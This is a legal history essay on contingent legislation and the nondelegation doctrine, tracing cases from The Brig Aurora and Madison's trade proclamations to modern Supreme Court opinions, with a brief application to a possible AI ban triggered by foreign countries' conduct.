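# Contingent legislation in US law: from The Brig Aurora to Field v. Clark, and what it means for an AI ban triggered by other countries' conduct

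## What is contingent legislation?

Contingent legislation is a statute that is complete when Congress passes it but whose operation depends on a later event. Congress writes the rule, names the event that will make it take effect or stop applying, and usually tells an official to determine whether the event has occurred. The phrase appears at the top of the printed report of *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, an 1813 U.S. Supreme Court decision upholding a ban on British imports that took effect after President Madison announced a change in French policy. Some of the best-known American examples concern foreign trade, where Congress often wants to respond to another government's conduct but cannot predict what that government will do.

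Contingent legislation raises a constitutional question because the Constitution divides power among three branches. Article I places "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. Article II gives the President the executive power, which includes carrying out the laws, and Article III gives the judicial power to the courts. If an import ban begins only when the President announces something, an importer who loses a cargo to customs officers can argue that Congress unconstitutionally gave the President its power to decide whether to impose the ban.

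That argument rests on the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand its legislative power to others. No clause states the rule explicitly. According to the Heritage Foundation's essay on the subject, much of the scholarship has therefore turned to the practice of the early Congresses. Judges infer the rule from the grant of power to Congress, sometimes drawing on the English philosopher John Locke, who reasoned that a legislature holds its power from the people and therefore "cannot pass it over to others."

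In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a dissent joined by two colleagues that it matters who makes the rules. A bill must pass two houses whose members are elected at different times and by different constituencies, and it then needs either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In Gorsuch's view, the process is meant to be difficult, because the difficulty forces deliberation, gives minorities votes that others have to bargain for, keeps the rules fairly stable and lets voters see whom to hold responsible. He argued that legislators who pass a hard choice to an official can take credit for acting and then blame the official for the result. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion Gorsuch was attacking, answered that Congress cannot carry out its programs without leaving discretion to officials, and that if the modest delegation in that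 case was invalid, "then most of Government is unconstitutional."

Scholars disagree about whether the founding generation recognized any such limit. Mortenson and Bagley's *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) argued that it did not, and that Congress could delegate as broadly as it wished if it kept the ability to take the power back. Wurman's reply that year, *Nondelegation at the Founding*, found the record messy but concluded that Congress had to settle "important subjects" itself and could leave only the details to the executive. Wurman cites a 1798 debate in which members of the House objected that a bill allowing the President to raise an army in case of war, invasion or immediate danger of invasion gave away legislative power. Representative Sewall replied that the bill merely authorized the President to act "in case of certain contingencies happening." Lawyers have used contingencies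 to defend statutes against the charge of delegation ever since.

The doctrine has rarely constrained Congress in practice. In a case about a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) repeated that legislative power belongs to Congress "and to no other," but also that Congress may leave officials discretion in carrying out a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle," meaning enough guidance to show what policy the official must pursue and where the authority stops. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on that decision, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), counted only two occasions on which the Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much, both in 1935. Gorsuch also dissented in the 2025 case and wanted a stricter rule, but he described it as traditional for Congress to make a statute's effect conditional on facts that the executive finds.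 The justices who are content with the present test and those who would tighten it therefore both accept the basic device. They disagree about how much an official may decide in applying the statute, and that depends on how Congress drafts it.

### The five parts of a contingent statute

An invented example makes the drafting choices easier to see. Norland is an imaginary country that sells glass to the United States, and its government has begun to talk of charging American ships extra in its harbors. Congress passes this Act:

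> If the President finds that Norland charges American ships a higher harbor fee than it charges its own ships, the President shall announce the finding by proclamation. Beginning thirty days after the proclamation, no person may import glass made in Norland, and customs officers shall seize any that arrives. The ban ends when the President proclaims that Norland charges equal fees, or after four years, whichever comes first.

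The rule is the ban itself. Congress has chosen the country, the product, the forbidden conduct and the penalty, and the President adds nothing to them. A glass importer can read the Act on the day it becomes law and know exactly what will be illegal if the ban begins, but not whether it will ever begin.

That depends on the trigger, the event named in the statute that switches the rule on or off. Here it is a difference between two harbor fees. A careful drafter would ask whether a higher fee at one small port counts, and what happens if Norland charges everyone the same fee but refunds its own shipowners. Congress can settle such points in the text or leave them to whoever applies the Act.

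An official has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and that decision is called the finding. The Norland Act gives this job to the President. Congress could have given it to the Secretary of Commerce instead, and it could have added a deadline or a list of evidence to consult. If the law says the President "shall" announce a finding of unequal fees, the President has to announce it, and the ban follows. The word "may" would give the President much more power, including the power to find unequal fees and still do nothing. Even "shall" leaves some discretion, because nothing in the Norland Act requires the President to look into harbor fees.

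The announcement must take a set form, in this case a proclamation. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) divides presidential proclamations into ceremonial ones, such as George Washington's for a day of thanksgiving in 1789, and substantive ones, which typically make legal pronouncements about international trade, national emergencies or federal land. A President's signature alone does not give a proclamation legal force. Richards (2021), in the Service's *Executive Orders*, explained that the President needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and quoted a congressional committee's view that without it a proclamation is "at best hortatory." If the President banned Norland's glass by proclamation without an Act, importers would question the President's authority to do so. The Act provides that authority, and the proclamation supplies the one thing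 that Congress left open.

Presidents usually address executive orders to government officials and proclamations to the public, but Richards found no firm difference in legal effect. A statute can still require one form. The immigration laws, for example, let the President suspend the entry of foreign nationals "by proclamation." Federal law requires the government to publish proclamations of general legal effect in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, so importers can find them there. Other statutes require a certification, a signed statement that the trigger has occurred, which the official often sends to Congress.

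The remaining part is the consequence and its end date. Under the Norland Act, glass imports become illegal only after thirty days, which gives a ship already at sea some chance of arriving in time. The four-year limit means that supporters of the ban have to win a new vote to keep it. Without the limit, the ban would last until Congress repealed it, and a President who liked the ban could veto the repeal.

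### A fact, a judgment, or a power to write the rule

People often call three different arrangements "delegation," and a few changes of wording can turn the Norland Act from one into another.

As it stands, the Act depends on whether Norland's fees are equal, a fact on which two honest people reading the fee schedules should agree. Congress has decided what should happen in either event, and the President reports which event has occurred. The Supreme Court had this sort of arrangement in mind in 1892, when it called the President "the mere agent of the law-making department" in *Field v. Clark*, another tariff case.

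Now suppose the trigger reads "if the President finds that Norland treats American shipping unfairly." Congress still wrote the ban, and the importer still knows what it would forbid. But whether Americans may buy the glass now depends partly on the President's own standard of fairness. Without misreporting any facts, one President might think a higher fee fair because American ships are larger and need more dredging, while the next might think an equal fee unfair because Norland's inspectors are slow.

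The boundary between fact and judgment is less clear than the two versions of the Norland Act suggest. Gorsuch's own example of executive fact-finding is the Brooklyn Bridge, which Congress allowed to be built only if the Secretary of War found that it would not interfere with navigation of the East River. The Supreme Court called this ascertaining a fact, but it was at least partly a forecast, and engineers could have disagreed about it. A single sentence of Sewall's army bill included both a declaration of war, which anyone can check, and "immediate danger of invasion," which is an assessment. A trigger that requires judgment can still be valid under present law. Kagan pointed out that many federal statutes impose duties that depend on what an official considers feasible. But the looser the trigger, the weaker the claim that the official is only reporting an event, and the more a lawyer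 defending the statute would have to rely on the guidance that Congress gave.

A third version of the Act goes further: "The President may regulate trade with Norland as the national interest requires." Here Congress names a subject and lets an official write the rule, which is what the nondelegation doctrine exists to prevent. The importer can't tell from the text whether glass or any other import will be illegal, or when. The President might ban glass, tax timber or do nothing, and might change course a year later.

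The justices in *Gundy* disagreed about whether the statute was contingent legislation. Congress had required convicted sex offenders to register. For the roughly half a million people convicted before the statute, it gave the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of the requirements. Gorsuch read those words as a power to write a criminal code, because the Attorney General could register all of these people, some of them or none, and successive Attorneys General had taken different positions. Kagan read the same words in light of the whole statute and concluded that Congress had already decided that the earlier offenders must register, and that the Attorney General could only delay their registration while working out practical problems. Gundy's side conceded that the statute would probably be constitutional on Kagan's reading. The classification can therefore decide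 the case, and it may depend on how a court reads a single phrase.

A statute with a clear trigger still leaves the President to write the rule if its consequence is open-ended. Congress might provide that if Norland charges unequal harbor fees, "the President may impose such restrictions on trade as the President thinks fit." Anyone could check the fees, but the President would still decide what the restrictions were after publishing the finding. The trigger and the consequence need to be examined separately, because Congress may define only one of them precisely.

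Even if both are precise, part of Gorsuch's complaint remains. Members of Congress who vote for the Norland Act have voted for the ban itself, and voters can hold them accountable for that. But members can also vote for the Act hoping the ban never begins, and if glass prices later jump, they can point to the President's finding. The more that finding depended on the President's judgment, the more convincing the excuse will sound.

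### Start clauses and lapse clauses

A trigger can begin a ban or end one. Under a start clause, a ban begins only after a finding. Under a lapse clause, a ban already in force ends or is suspended after a finding. Ballotpedia's short definition, which describes contingent legislation as going into effect once certain conditions are met, covers only start clauses. The Norland Act has one clause of each kind, as did the 1810 statute behind *The Brig Aurora*. The four-year limit is neither, because it ends the ban on a set date without a finding.

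The two clauses differ in practice when the official does nothing. Under a start clause, the conduct stays legal, so a President who dislikes the ban can keep it from beginning by never making the finding. Under a lapse clause, the ban stays in place, and those who want it gone must persuade the official to act. Congress can make such a ban quite hard to lift. Richards described how Congress wrote into statute sanctions that Presidents had imposed on Russia by executive order, and prescribed how a President may terminate them. A President can no longer drop those sanctions simply by signing a new order.

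A national ban on advanced AI could include a start clause, so that American developers have to stop only once rival countries have stopped too. A drafter who wants the ban to begin immediately but fears that another government will carry on could use a lapse clause instead, which would end or pause the ban when an official found that the other government had done so. Both clauses would depend on conduct inside other countries' laboratories and data centers, which is far harder to observe than a harbor fee.

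## What did the Supreme Court decide in The Brig Aurora?

*The Brig Aurora* arose from the wars between Britain and Napoleon's France, in which each government tried to stop neutral ships from trading with the other. Congress responded with a series of trade bans. President Madison's announcement triggered one of them, and a man who lost his cargo under that ban took the constitutional objection to the Supreme Court. The Court rejected the objection in two sentences.

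### The edicts and the American statutes

The British government's account, printed in *The Gazette*, blames France for the quarrel. France had declared that it would confiscate any ship that touched at a British port or that a British warship had stopped and searched. Britain retaliated in January 1807 with an Order in Council, a rule that the king issues on the advice of ministers. A harsher order on November 11, 1807 forbade neutral ships to sail to France, or to countries that shut out British trade at France's demand, unless they first called at a British port. An American captain bound for Bordeaux could not satisfy both governments, because the stop that Britain required was grounds for confiscation in France.

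The United States first tried an embargo, which kept its own ships in port. In 1809, Congress lifted the embargo for most of the world and aimed a narrower measure, the Non-Intercourse Act of March 1, at Britain and France. From May 20, the act banned importing any goods from British or French territory, and British or French goods from anywhere else. Owners forfeited banned goods to the government, along with anything else they had on board, and also owed three times the value of the banned goods.

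Section 11 of the Act, a lapse clause, authorized the President to proclaim that Britain or France had revoked or changed its edicts so that they no longer violated American neutral commerce, after which trade with that country could resume. Madison issued such a proclamation for Britain in April 1809 but had to withdraw it when the British government disowned the agreement behind it. The Act was also temporary, and Congress extended most of it once before letting it expire on May 1, 1810.

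On the same day, Congress reversed its approach, leaving trade with both countries open while continuing to exclude their warships. To give each country an incentive to revoke its edicts, section 4 of the new Act provided that if either did so before March 3, 1811, the President "shall declare" the fact by proclamation. The other country then had three months to revoke its own edicts. If it did not, nine sections of the expired 1809 Act, including the import ban, would revive against that country alone.

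The start clause therefore depended on one country revoking and the other failing to follow within three months. Congress told the President to announce the revocation but gave nobody the job of announcing the failure. The nine sections also left out the old section 11, so the Act offered no clear way to lift the revived ban if the second country revoked after the deadline. They left out the old expiry date too. The first gap soon mattered in court, and the second in Congress.

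### The voyage and the seizure

Madison made the finding on November 2, 1810, in *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France*. He quoted section 4 in full, stated that the government had official word that the French edicts had ceased to have effect the day before, and ended the restrictions on France. He cited no other evidence, and the French revocation later turned out to be doubtful. The proclamation mentioned Britain only in the quotation, but its date started Britain's three months, which ran out on February 2, 1811.

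The printed report of the Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* supplies the dates of the voyage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2, 1810 | Madison proclaims that France has revoked its edicts |
| December 11, 1810 | The *Aurora* clears out from Liverpool |
| December 13, 1810 | News of the proclamation reaches Liverpool |
| December 16, 1810 | The *Aurora* sails |
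| February 2, 1811 | Britain's three months end and the import ban revives |
| February 2–20, 1811 | The *Aurora* arrives at New Orleans at some point in this period |
| February 20, 1811 | The government seizes the cargo |
| March 2, 1811 | Congress puts the ban on British goods into force by its own vote |
| February 26, 1813 | The Supreme Court upholds the forfeiture |

The Court heard argument in The Brig Aurora on February 23, 1813, and decided the case three days later, according to *Dates of Supreme Court Decisions and Arguments* (Ashmore 2006), a list that the Court's library drew mainly from the Court's handwritten minutes. The published report of the case dates the argument to 1813 but misprints the year of the opinion as 1812.

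News of the proclamation took almost six weeks to reach Liverpool. The *Aurora* had finished its departure formalities by then but stayed in port three more days, so its master could have heard that Britain was now on notice. He could not have known how Britain would respond. The crossing took at least seven weeks, and if the British cabinet had revoked its orders in mid-January, he would probably have reached New Orleans before the news did.

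Congress was not much better informed. On March 2, a month after the February 2 deadline, it passed a supplementary Act that still had to let owners apply to recover cargoes seized before anyone had established whether Britain had revoked its orders in time.

The 1811 Act was mainly meant to base the ban on a direct vote of Congress. Section 3 ordered the nine old sections into full force against Britain "immediately," until the President proclaimed a British revocation. The Act therefore set a condition for ending the ban but none for starting it. Section 1 protected ships that belonged entirely to American citizens and had left a British port before February 2, along with any goods on board that were also entirely American-owned.

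The ban on British goods thus depended on Madison's proclamation alone for four weeks, from February 2 to March 2, 1811. The *Aurora* arrived during those weeks, and the district court at New Orleans condemned its cargo. Robert Burnside, a local citizen who claimed the goods, appealed.

### Ingersoll's argument and Law's reply

Joseph Ingersoll, who represented Burnside, argued mostly about fairness, though he is remembered for claiming that Congress had handed over its power. He said the importer had not meant to break any law. The ship had cleared before the news arrived, and nobody had proved that those responsible for it learned of the proclamation before it sailed. Even if they had, the ban might never have begun, because Britain still had until February 2 to revoke its orders. Importing was lawful until that day and illegal from then on if Britain had not revoked them, which nobody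 in America could yet know. Ingersoll argued that the government's reading made it impossible "for the most innocent and most wary to escape punishment."

He proposed to solve the problem with the wording of the 1809 Act. Congress had originally delayed the ban until "the twentieth day of May next" to give traders some warning. He argued that if the Act was revived on February 2, 1811, it should count as a new enactment on that date, and "May next" would mean May 1811. The *Aurora* would then have arrived about three months before the ban took effect. The Court could have accepted this argument without striking anything down, and the ban would still have applied to later cargoes.

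Ingersoll also noted, correctly, that section 4 assigned nobody to determine whether Britain had failed to act. "Whoever heard of a conditional penal law," he asked, whose condition the accused had to decide for himself, and could decide only after the law had become absolute? In his view the President had no authority over that question, so every importer had to decide it alone.

Ingersoll then made a very short constitutional argument. He said that Congress could not transfer legislative power to the President, and that making a law's revival depend on a proclamation gave "to that proclamation the force of a law." He next cited the Act of March 2, 1811. He reasoned that if Congress had to order the old sections into effect "immediately" in March, they could not have been in effect in February, so Congress must have kept for itself the power to decide whether the condition had been met.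 That inference is weak, because Section 1 of the same Act protected certain American cargoes from forfeiture, and there would have been little need for that if the ban had not begun. But Congress also wrote of any infraction "or presumed infraction" of the 1810 Act, which suggests that some members were unsure whether it had.

John Law replied for the government that the master must be presumed to have known of the proclamation, since the news reached Liverpool three days before the ship left. He argued that "May 20" in the 1809 Act meant May 20, 1809, and that by the time the Act expired those words had no more effect than if Congress had crossed them out. Law also denied that Congress had transferred any legislative power, saying it had "only prescribed the evidence" of a fact on which the law would go into effect.

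In Law's answer, a proclamation is evidence of a fact, much as a birth certificate can prove that someone is old enough to vote but does not set the voting age. On this view, France's and Britain's conduct triggered the American ban, and Madison only certified part of that conduct.

The comparison to a birth certificate does not quite fit the statute. A birth certificate issued late does not change anyone's age, but under section 4 the three months ran from the date of the proclamation, not from the date of the French revocation. If Madison had waited until January to announce the revocation, Britain's three months would have ended in April and the *Aurora*'s cargo would have come in lawfully. The proclamation was therefore part of what made the ban begin, even though Madison had no say over what the ban contained.

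Law's description suits the 1811 Act better. In that Act, Congress expressly made the President's proclamation the only admissible evidence of a British revocation in lawsuits under the 1810 Act. This settled, for the future, Ingersoll's problem of each importer having to discover the facts, but it did so by preventing importers from proving in court that Britain had changed its policy if the President had not announced it.

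### Justice Johnson's answer

Justice William Johnson, writing for the Court, began with who owned the goods. If they were American-owned, the 1811 Act could save them. Burnside relied on the bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for a cargo, which described the goods as shipped for an American citizen but did not name the citizen. Two clerks from a Liverpool firm had testified that John Richardson of Liverpool shipped them, without saying for whom. Johnson thought Burnside could easily have settled the matter with his correspondence or with witnesses in Europe. Because he had not, the Court concluded that the goods were not American-owned. Johnson also refused to make the government plead that the goods were foreign, because the claimant had to establish his own defense.

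The Court reached the constitutional question partly because the evidence did not show that both the ship and the goods were American. If it had, the exemption would have covered Burnside, and the Court could have decided the case without asking whether Congress may make a ban depend on a proclamation.

Johnson answered that the Court could see "no sufficient reason, why the legislature should not exercise its discretion" to revive the 1809 Act "either expressly or conditionally." In his only other sentence on the subject, he wrote that the Act's expiry clause did not stop Congress from extending the Act later, on the occurrence of "any subsequent combination of events."

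The second sentence answers a different objection from Ingersoll's. Nobody in the reported argument had denied that Congress can change its mind after setting an end date. The first sentence is all Johnson wrote on delegation itself, and in it he treats legislating conditionally as an ordinary use of legislative judgment. If Congress may revive a ban today, it may also decide today that the ban will revive if something happens. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks all laws must be unconditional, but it does not answer Ingersoll's narrower complaint that the condition included an act by the President.

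Johnson answered the May 20 argument more fully. He held that when Congress revives an act, it gives the act "precisely that force and effect" it had when it expired. By May 1, 1810, the date in the 1809 Act had passed almost a year earlier, so it no longer delayed anything. Delaying the ban until May would also have contradicted Congress's instruction that the old sections should have full force after three months. The ban therefore began on February 2, 1811, and Burnside lost the cargo. The Court did not discuss whether it was unfair to punish someone who could not have known that the ban would begin. Importers got relief only from Congress, which limited it to American owners.

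### How far the decision reaches

The Court upheld a revived import ban that depended on the conduct of two foreign governments and on a presidential proclamation about one of them. It confirmed the result within weeks in *The Schooner Anne*, argued on March 12, 1813, where it treated the 1809 Act as having been in force between February 2 and March 2, 1811, because of Madison's proclamation. Congress's power to make a law depend on a condition has been settled since then. But *The Brig Aurora* gives very little guidance on how much an official may do in deciding whether the condition has occurred.

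Johnson did not adopt Law's theory that the proclamation was only evidence, and he did not offer another. The outcome is equally consistent with the view that Congress may delegate anything it likes and the view that it may ask the President only to report facts. A later editor of the printed report evidently thought the decision needed a reason, and added a note suggesting that the statute could stand as "a mere act of executive administration," a phrase borrowed from a Pennsylvania judge. Lawyers who cite the case for a theory of delegation likewise have to supply the reasoning themselves.

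The Court also did not set a standard for how definite a trigger has to be. The trigger in the 1810 Act could require judgment. Anyone could have confirmed an outright French repeal by reading it, but the Act also covered a country that only modified its edicts, provided they ceased "to violate the neutral commerce of the United States." To apply those words to a partial change, a President would need a view of neutral ships' rights under international law, which Britain, France and the United States had disputed for years. Johnson did not discuss whether this was a question of fact or of policy. In 1892, Justice Lamar simply classed it as a defined fact.

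The Court did not examine whether the President's finding was true either. In the argument as reported, Ingersoll objected to the proclamation's legal effect but never claimed that France had failed to revoke its edicts. The decision is therefore no authority on whether a President's finding binds the courts even if it is false.

Some of today's justices have supplied, in different ways, the reasoning that Johnson left out. Thomas (2015), in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*, called *The Brig Aurora* the Court's first case on conditional legislation. He argued that such statutes, at least as the Court described them in 1892, require the President only to find a fact, which a court can review, and not to legislate. He added that some early statutes required more than fact-finding, and suggested that the Constitution probably allows the President more discretion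 in foreign relations.

That second point became the main one in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 tariff decision. Thomas, now in dissent, listed *The Brig Aurora* first among cases in which the Court had rejected challenges to delegations of power over foreign commerce. He argued that nobody at the founding had a core private right to import goods, so Congress could give the President wide control over imports. Gorsuch, who voted the other way, took a narrower lesson from the early trade statutes in general. He wrote that Congress had "set the important policies" and left the executive to find facts or fill in details.

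Johnson's opinion fits Gorsuch's description at least as well as Thomas's. Madison did not choose the goods, the penalty or the length of Britain's grace period. Johnson also wrote of the legislature's discretion in general terms and did not say that it mattered that the case concerned foreign trade, which helps anyone who wants to apply the case to domestic law. The facts make that harder, because all nine of the revived sections dealt with foreign ships, imported goods and the penalties for bringing them in or handling them, and Burnside stood to lose a cargo from Liverpool. The Court did not have to consider a statute that would make Americans stop purely domestic work because of a President's finding about a foreign government.

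## What happens when a finding is mistaken, withdrawn or takes people by surprise?

In *The Brig Aurora*, the Supreme Court did not consider whether France had actually revoked its edicts. Madison had made two findings under the trade statutes of 1809 and 1810. The first was wrong, and he tried to withdraw it less than four months later. The second, about France, started the ban under which Burnside lost the *Aurora*'s cargo. It was probably wrong too, but Madison stood by it.

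### The Erskine agreement

Madison made the first finding under section 11, the lapse clause of the Non-Intercourse Act of 1809. David Erskine, the British envoy in Washington, had instructions to offer to withdraw the Orders in Council on three conditions, which Henry Adams sets out in *History of the United States of America*. The United States had to lift its restrictions on Britain while keeping those on France, give up any claim to a wartime trade with enemy colonies that was closed to it in peacetime, and accept that Britain could capture American ships trading with countries that applied the French decrees. The instructions, which appear in the House of Commons debates for June 2, 1809, show that the foreign secretary, George Canning, took at least the first condition from Erskine's reports of conversations with Madison and his colleagues.

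Erskine knew that the President could not bind Congress to such terms, and he expected the talks to collapse if he insisted on them. He treated the conditions as already met or unimportant, and did not formally show anyone his instructions. On April 19, 1809, he wrote to the Secretary of State, saying he was authorized to declare that the orders "will have been withdrawn" for the United States on June 10. Madison issued his proclamation the same day.

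Congress had provided for a country revoking its edicts, but Madison announced a revocation that was still seven weeks away. He had not asked to see Erskine's instructions and did not wait for the British government to ratify the agreement. The French minister in Washington complained to Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin that the Americans had "only promises" and that twelve hundred ships had already left port. Gallatin replied that the offers could not be refused.

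On June 10, the day trade officially reopened, news arrived that on April 26 London had replaced its main order with a blockade of Holland, France and Italy. The new blockade was hard to reconcile with Britain having just authorized its envoy, Erskine, to give up the whole system. Erskine assured the government in writing that the two matters were unconnected, and Madison told Jefferson that he still expected Britain to keep its envoy's word. Congress adjourned on June 28 without providing for the agreement's possible failure. Canning had received the agreement on May 22 and rejected it within days, but the news did not reach America until July 21.

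Madison had a decent case. Erskine, an accredited envoy, had told him in writing that he had authority to negotiate, and waiting for London's answer would have kept trade closed for another three months. Even the opposition applauded, and Barent Gardenier, a Federalist congressman, thanked the President for his "promptitude and frankness." Canning later said that the Americans could not have believed that Erskine was following his instructions, but Adams disagreed and called Canning's own conduct "an effort of sheer violence."

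The legal criticism is harder to answer. Section 11 allowed Madison to issue a proclamation but did not require him to, so he could have waited until June 10 had passed or until London confirmed. Adams concluded that Madison had certainly exceeded his powers in April, whatever one thought of his attempt to repair the damage in August.

By July, merchants had shipped nearly two years' accumulated produce, much of it to Britain, and restoring the ban could not bring those goods back. On July 27, Gallatin wrote, "Our property is now all afloat," and added that the country was less prepared to resist Britain than it had been a year earlier.

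It was also unclear how anyone could restore the ban. Gallatin thought it revived by itself once it became known that the supposed revocation had never happened. Madison's *Renewal of Trade*, the proclamation of August 9, 1809, follows that theory. He announced that Britain had not withdrawn the orders and that "consequently" the trade "is to be considered as under the operation of" the old acts, but he did not claim to impose anything.

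Gallatin told customs officers the same day not to enforce the penalties against ships that arrived in reliance on the agreement. London had made a similar allowance for American ships that cleared for Holland between April 19 and July 20. It was sensible to spare people who had trusted an official announcement, but Gallatin had no clear authority to do so. Adams thought Gallatin's instruction was an even greater stretch of authority than the August proclamation, though he also thought the President by then had little choice but to use whatever powers he needed.

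### The Orono and Marshall's ruling

The August proclamation reached the courts almost three years later, in May 1812, when Justice Joseph Story decided *The Orono* in the circuit court for Massachusetts. Supreme Court justices then also sat as trial and appeal judges in regional circuit courts.

The schooner *Orono* left Saco, Maine, on January 2, 1810, for Cayenne in French Guiana. Bad weather forced it into Demerara, a British-controlled colony, where its master sold the cargo on credit and took on a new one. Most of the new cargo came aboard after May 1, 1810, when the 1809 Act expired, but four or five hogsheads of rum and molasses came aboard earlier. The government sought to forfeit the ship on the ground that the ban was in force against Britain when those hogsheads were loaded.

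The government's lawyer first argued that the ban on Britain had never stopped being in force, because the April proclamation rested on a mistake of fact and was therefore void. Story rejected this argument. He wrote that a court could not determine whether the President had been mistaken, because it was not a court's job to "superintend the acts of the executive" or to decide on circumstances left to the President's sole discretion. Courts therefore had to treat the April proclamation as properly issued and as having completely suspended the ban. Story added that Congress had expressly recognized the proclamation in an Act of June 28, 1809.

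The government then needed the August proclamation to have revived the ban, but Story held that it had not. The President had "no common law prerogative to interdict commercial intercourse with any nation," so the power had to come from a statute. Section 11 gave the President power to lift the ban but contained no provision for reimposing it. Story ruled for the ship, but he certified that there had been reasonable cause to seize it, which protected the officers from being sued. He decided the cases of the *Franklin* and the *Amphitrite* the same way.

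Chief Justice John Marshall reached the same result in North Carolina on May 30, 1812. The surviving report, *President's Proclamation Declared Illegal*, is a single sentence reprinted from a newspaper, *Niles' Register*. It records that he held the August proclamation "not legal" but gives no reasons, so the argument for both decisions has to come from Story's opinion.

Story's first ruling also rules out Gallatin's theory. If a court may not ask whether the finding was true, a later discovery that it was false cannot restart the ban. The text of section 11 supports the same conclusion, because trade could resume after the proclamation, and the Act did not make continued trade depend on whether the proclamation was accurate.

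Together, the rulings meant that only Congress could reverse a mistaken finding. Congress met again in November 1809 and could have given the President power to restore the ban, but Story found no law that did so. Customs officers therefore enforced a ban without legal basis for almost nine months, and the courts declared it baseless only two years after it had ended. An owner whose ship was seized could eventually get it back, but a merchant who obeyed the August proclamation and stayed home received no compensation.

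Neither of these circuit rulings settled the law for the whole country. Story refused to review whether the finding was correct partly because of how much section 11 left to the President, and courts today do review some findings. His second ruling depends less on deference, because a power to lift a ban does not obviously include a power to reimpose it.

### The Cadore letter

Madison made the second finding under the start clause of the 1810 Act. It had greater consequences than the first, because announcing one country's revocation now set a three-month deadline for the other.

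On August 5, 1810, Napoleon's foreign minister, the Duke of Cadore, wrote to the American minister in Paris. He said that the Berlin and Milan decrees, the French edicts against neutral trade, were revoked and would have no effect after November 1, on the understanding that Britain would revoke its own orders or the United States would make Britain respect American rights. Madison took the letter as a revocation and issued a proclamation to that effect on November 2.

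Madison had learned from the Erskine affair to wait until the promised day had passed. But news took weeks to cross the Atlantic, so on November 2 nobody in Washington could know whether French officials had stopped applying the decrees the day before. He was still relying on a three-month-old promise about what a foreign government would do.

Madison's critics could also point to the wording of Cadore's letter. If France's revocation depended on Britain moving first, France had revoked nothing yet. Madison's best answer is that the letter offered an alternative to Britain moving first, and the 1810 Act already provided for it. Once he issued the proclamation, the United States would act against Britain unless Britain gave way. On this reading, France was accepting an American offer, and the Americans would fulfill the condition themselves afterwards.

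Other points favor Madison too. Congress had not said what form a revocation had to take or what evidence he needed. A signed letter from a foreign minister is an ordinary way for a government to state its policy, and the 1810 Act's "shall declare" gave him less room to wait than section 11 had. A President who rejected the letter would have had to tell Congress that the French government was lying, before French officials had a chance to show otherwise. In March 1811, Congress itself voted to put the ban on British goods into force, which suggests that a majority was willing to accept his reading, or at least its consequences.

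Later evidence counts against Madison's finding that France had revoked its decrees. Alfred Mahan, in *Sea Power in its Relations to the War of 1812* (1905), describes inconsistent French conduct after the supposed revocation and increasing signs of Napoleon's duplicity by 1812. In March 1812, a report by Cadore's successor treated the decrees as still in force. The British government cited the report as proof that France had never repealed them, and Joel Barlow, by then the American minister in Paris, pressed for stronger proof of repeal than a letter.

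The French government gave him a decree dated April 28, 1811, which declared that the Berlin and Milan decrees had not applied to American ships since November 1, 1810. Mahan calls it spurious. Even if it was genuine, it was dated almost six months after Madison's proclamation. It also gave as its reason the American law of March 2, 1811, which enforced the ban against Britain, but Congress had passed that law because France had supposedly already exempted American ships.

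The problem with the decree is clear from its text, even to readers who don't share Mahan's views on sea power. Mahan was unsympathetic to Madison and thought the United States should have built a navy, stopped relying on trade restrictions and gone to war by 1807.

Britain refused to accept the Cadore letter as a revocation and kept its orders. The American minister left London on February 28, 1811, and the restrictions on British trade lasted through the war that Congress declared on June 18, 1812. Britain revoked its orders that month, after seeing the 1811 decree, but the news came too late to prevent the war. The war can't be blamed on the finding alone. Mahan named disputes over neutral trade and the British practice of taking sailors off American ships as the two principal causes. But the finding did commit the United States to act against one offender, Britain, on the word of the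 other, France.

Neither the 1810 Act nor the supplementary Act of March 1811 gave Madison power to withdraw his finding. On Story's reasoning, a President who became convinced that France had lied would have had to ask Congress for a new law. A court following *The Orono* would also have refused to hear an importer's evidence that the decrees were still in force.

### When a proclamation takes effect

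An accurate finding can still take people by surprise. Ingersoll had made that complaint on behalf of the owner of the *Aurora*'s cargo, and the Court did not answer it. Sixty years later, in *Lapeyre v. United States* (1872), the justices had to decide whether a proclamation could take effect before it was published.

During the Civil War, people west of the Mississippi could send cotton to New Orleans if they sold it through a federal agent, who kept a quarter of it for the government. President Andrew Johnson signed a proclamation ending the restrictions on June 24, 1865. Officials sealed it and left it at the State Department, and newspapers first printed it on June 27. On June 26, a seller named Lapeyre transferred 476 bales to the agent in New Orleans, who kept 119 of them. Neither knew of the proclamation. Lapeyre sued for the proceeds of the 119 bales and won by five votes to four.

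Justice Noah Swayne, writing for four justices, held that the proclamation took effect once the President had signed it and the State Department had sealed it. Acts of Congress bind people from their date even before they are printed, and he saw no reason to treat proclamations differently. A written date also stays the same, whereas evidence of when a newspaper first carried the text might conflict or disappear. Justice David Davis supplied the fifth vote but agreed only with the result.

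Justice Ward Hunt answered for the dissenters that a person may proclaim by trumpet, voice or print, "but not by silence," and that nobody could learn anything from a document in an office closed to the public. He worried most about proclamations that make something illegal. Someone might do a lawful and even commendable act on June 24, only for the government to announce on June 27 that it had been a crime.

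*Lapeyre* only weakly supports that use of a proclamation. Johnson's proclamation removed a burden, and Lapeyre's lawyers stressed that no penalty was at stake and that the earlier date restored his rights. In *United States v. Norton* (1877), which also concerned the end of the cotton restrictions, the Court reaffirmed *Lapeyre* and treated a proclamation as operating from the beginning of its day, which can include hours before the President signed it. Giving someone a benefit a few hours early is much easier to defend than punishing someone for what they did in those hours.

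Congress has since dealt with most of Hunt's complaint. The Federal Register Act of 1935 covers proclamations that the government must publish. Until officials have filed such a proclamation and opened it to public inspection, it is not valid against anyone who does not actually know of it. This protects people who could not have known, but filing counts as notice to everyone, including people who never read the *Federal Register*, and the Act does not give anyone time to finish what they are doing.

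### Offenses committed before a ban ends

The end of a ban raises a different problem. In the early republic, someone who broke the law while a ban was in force often went free if the ban ended before the case was over.

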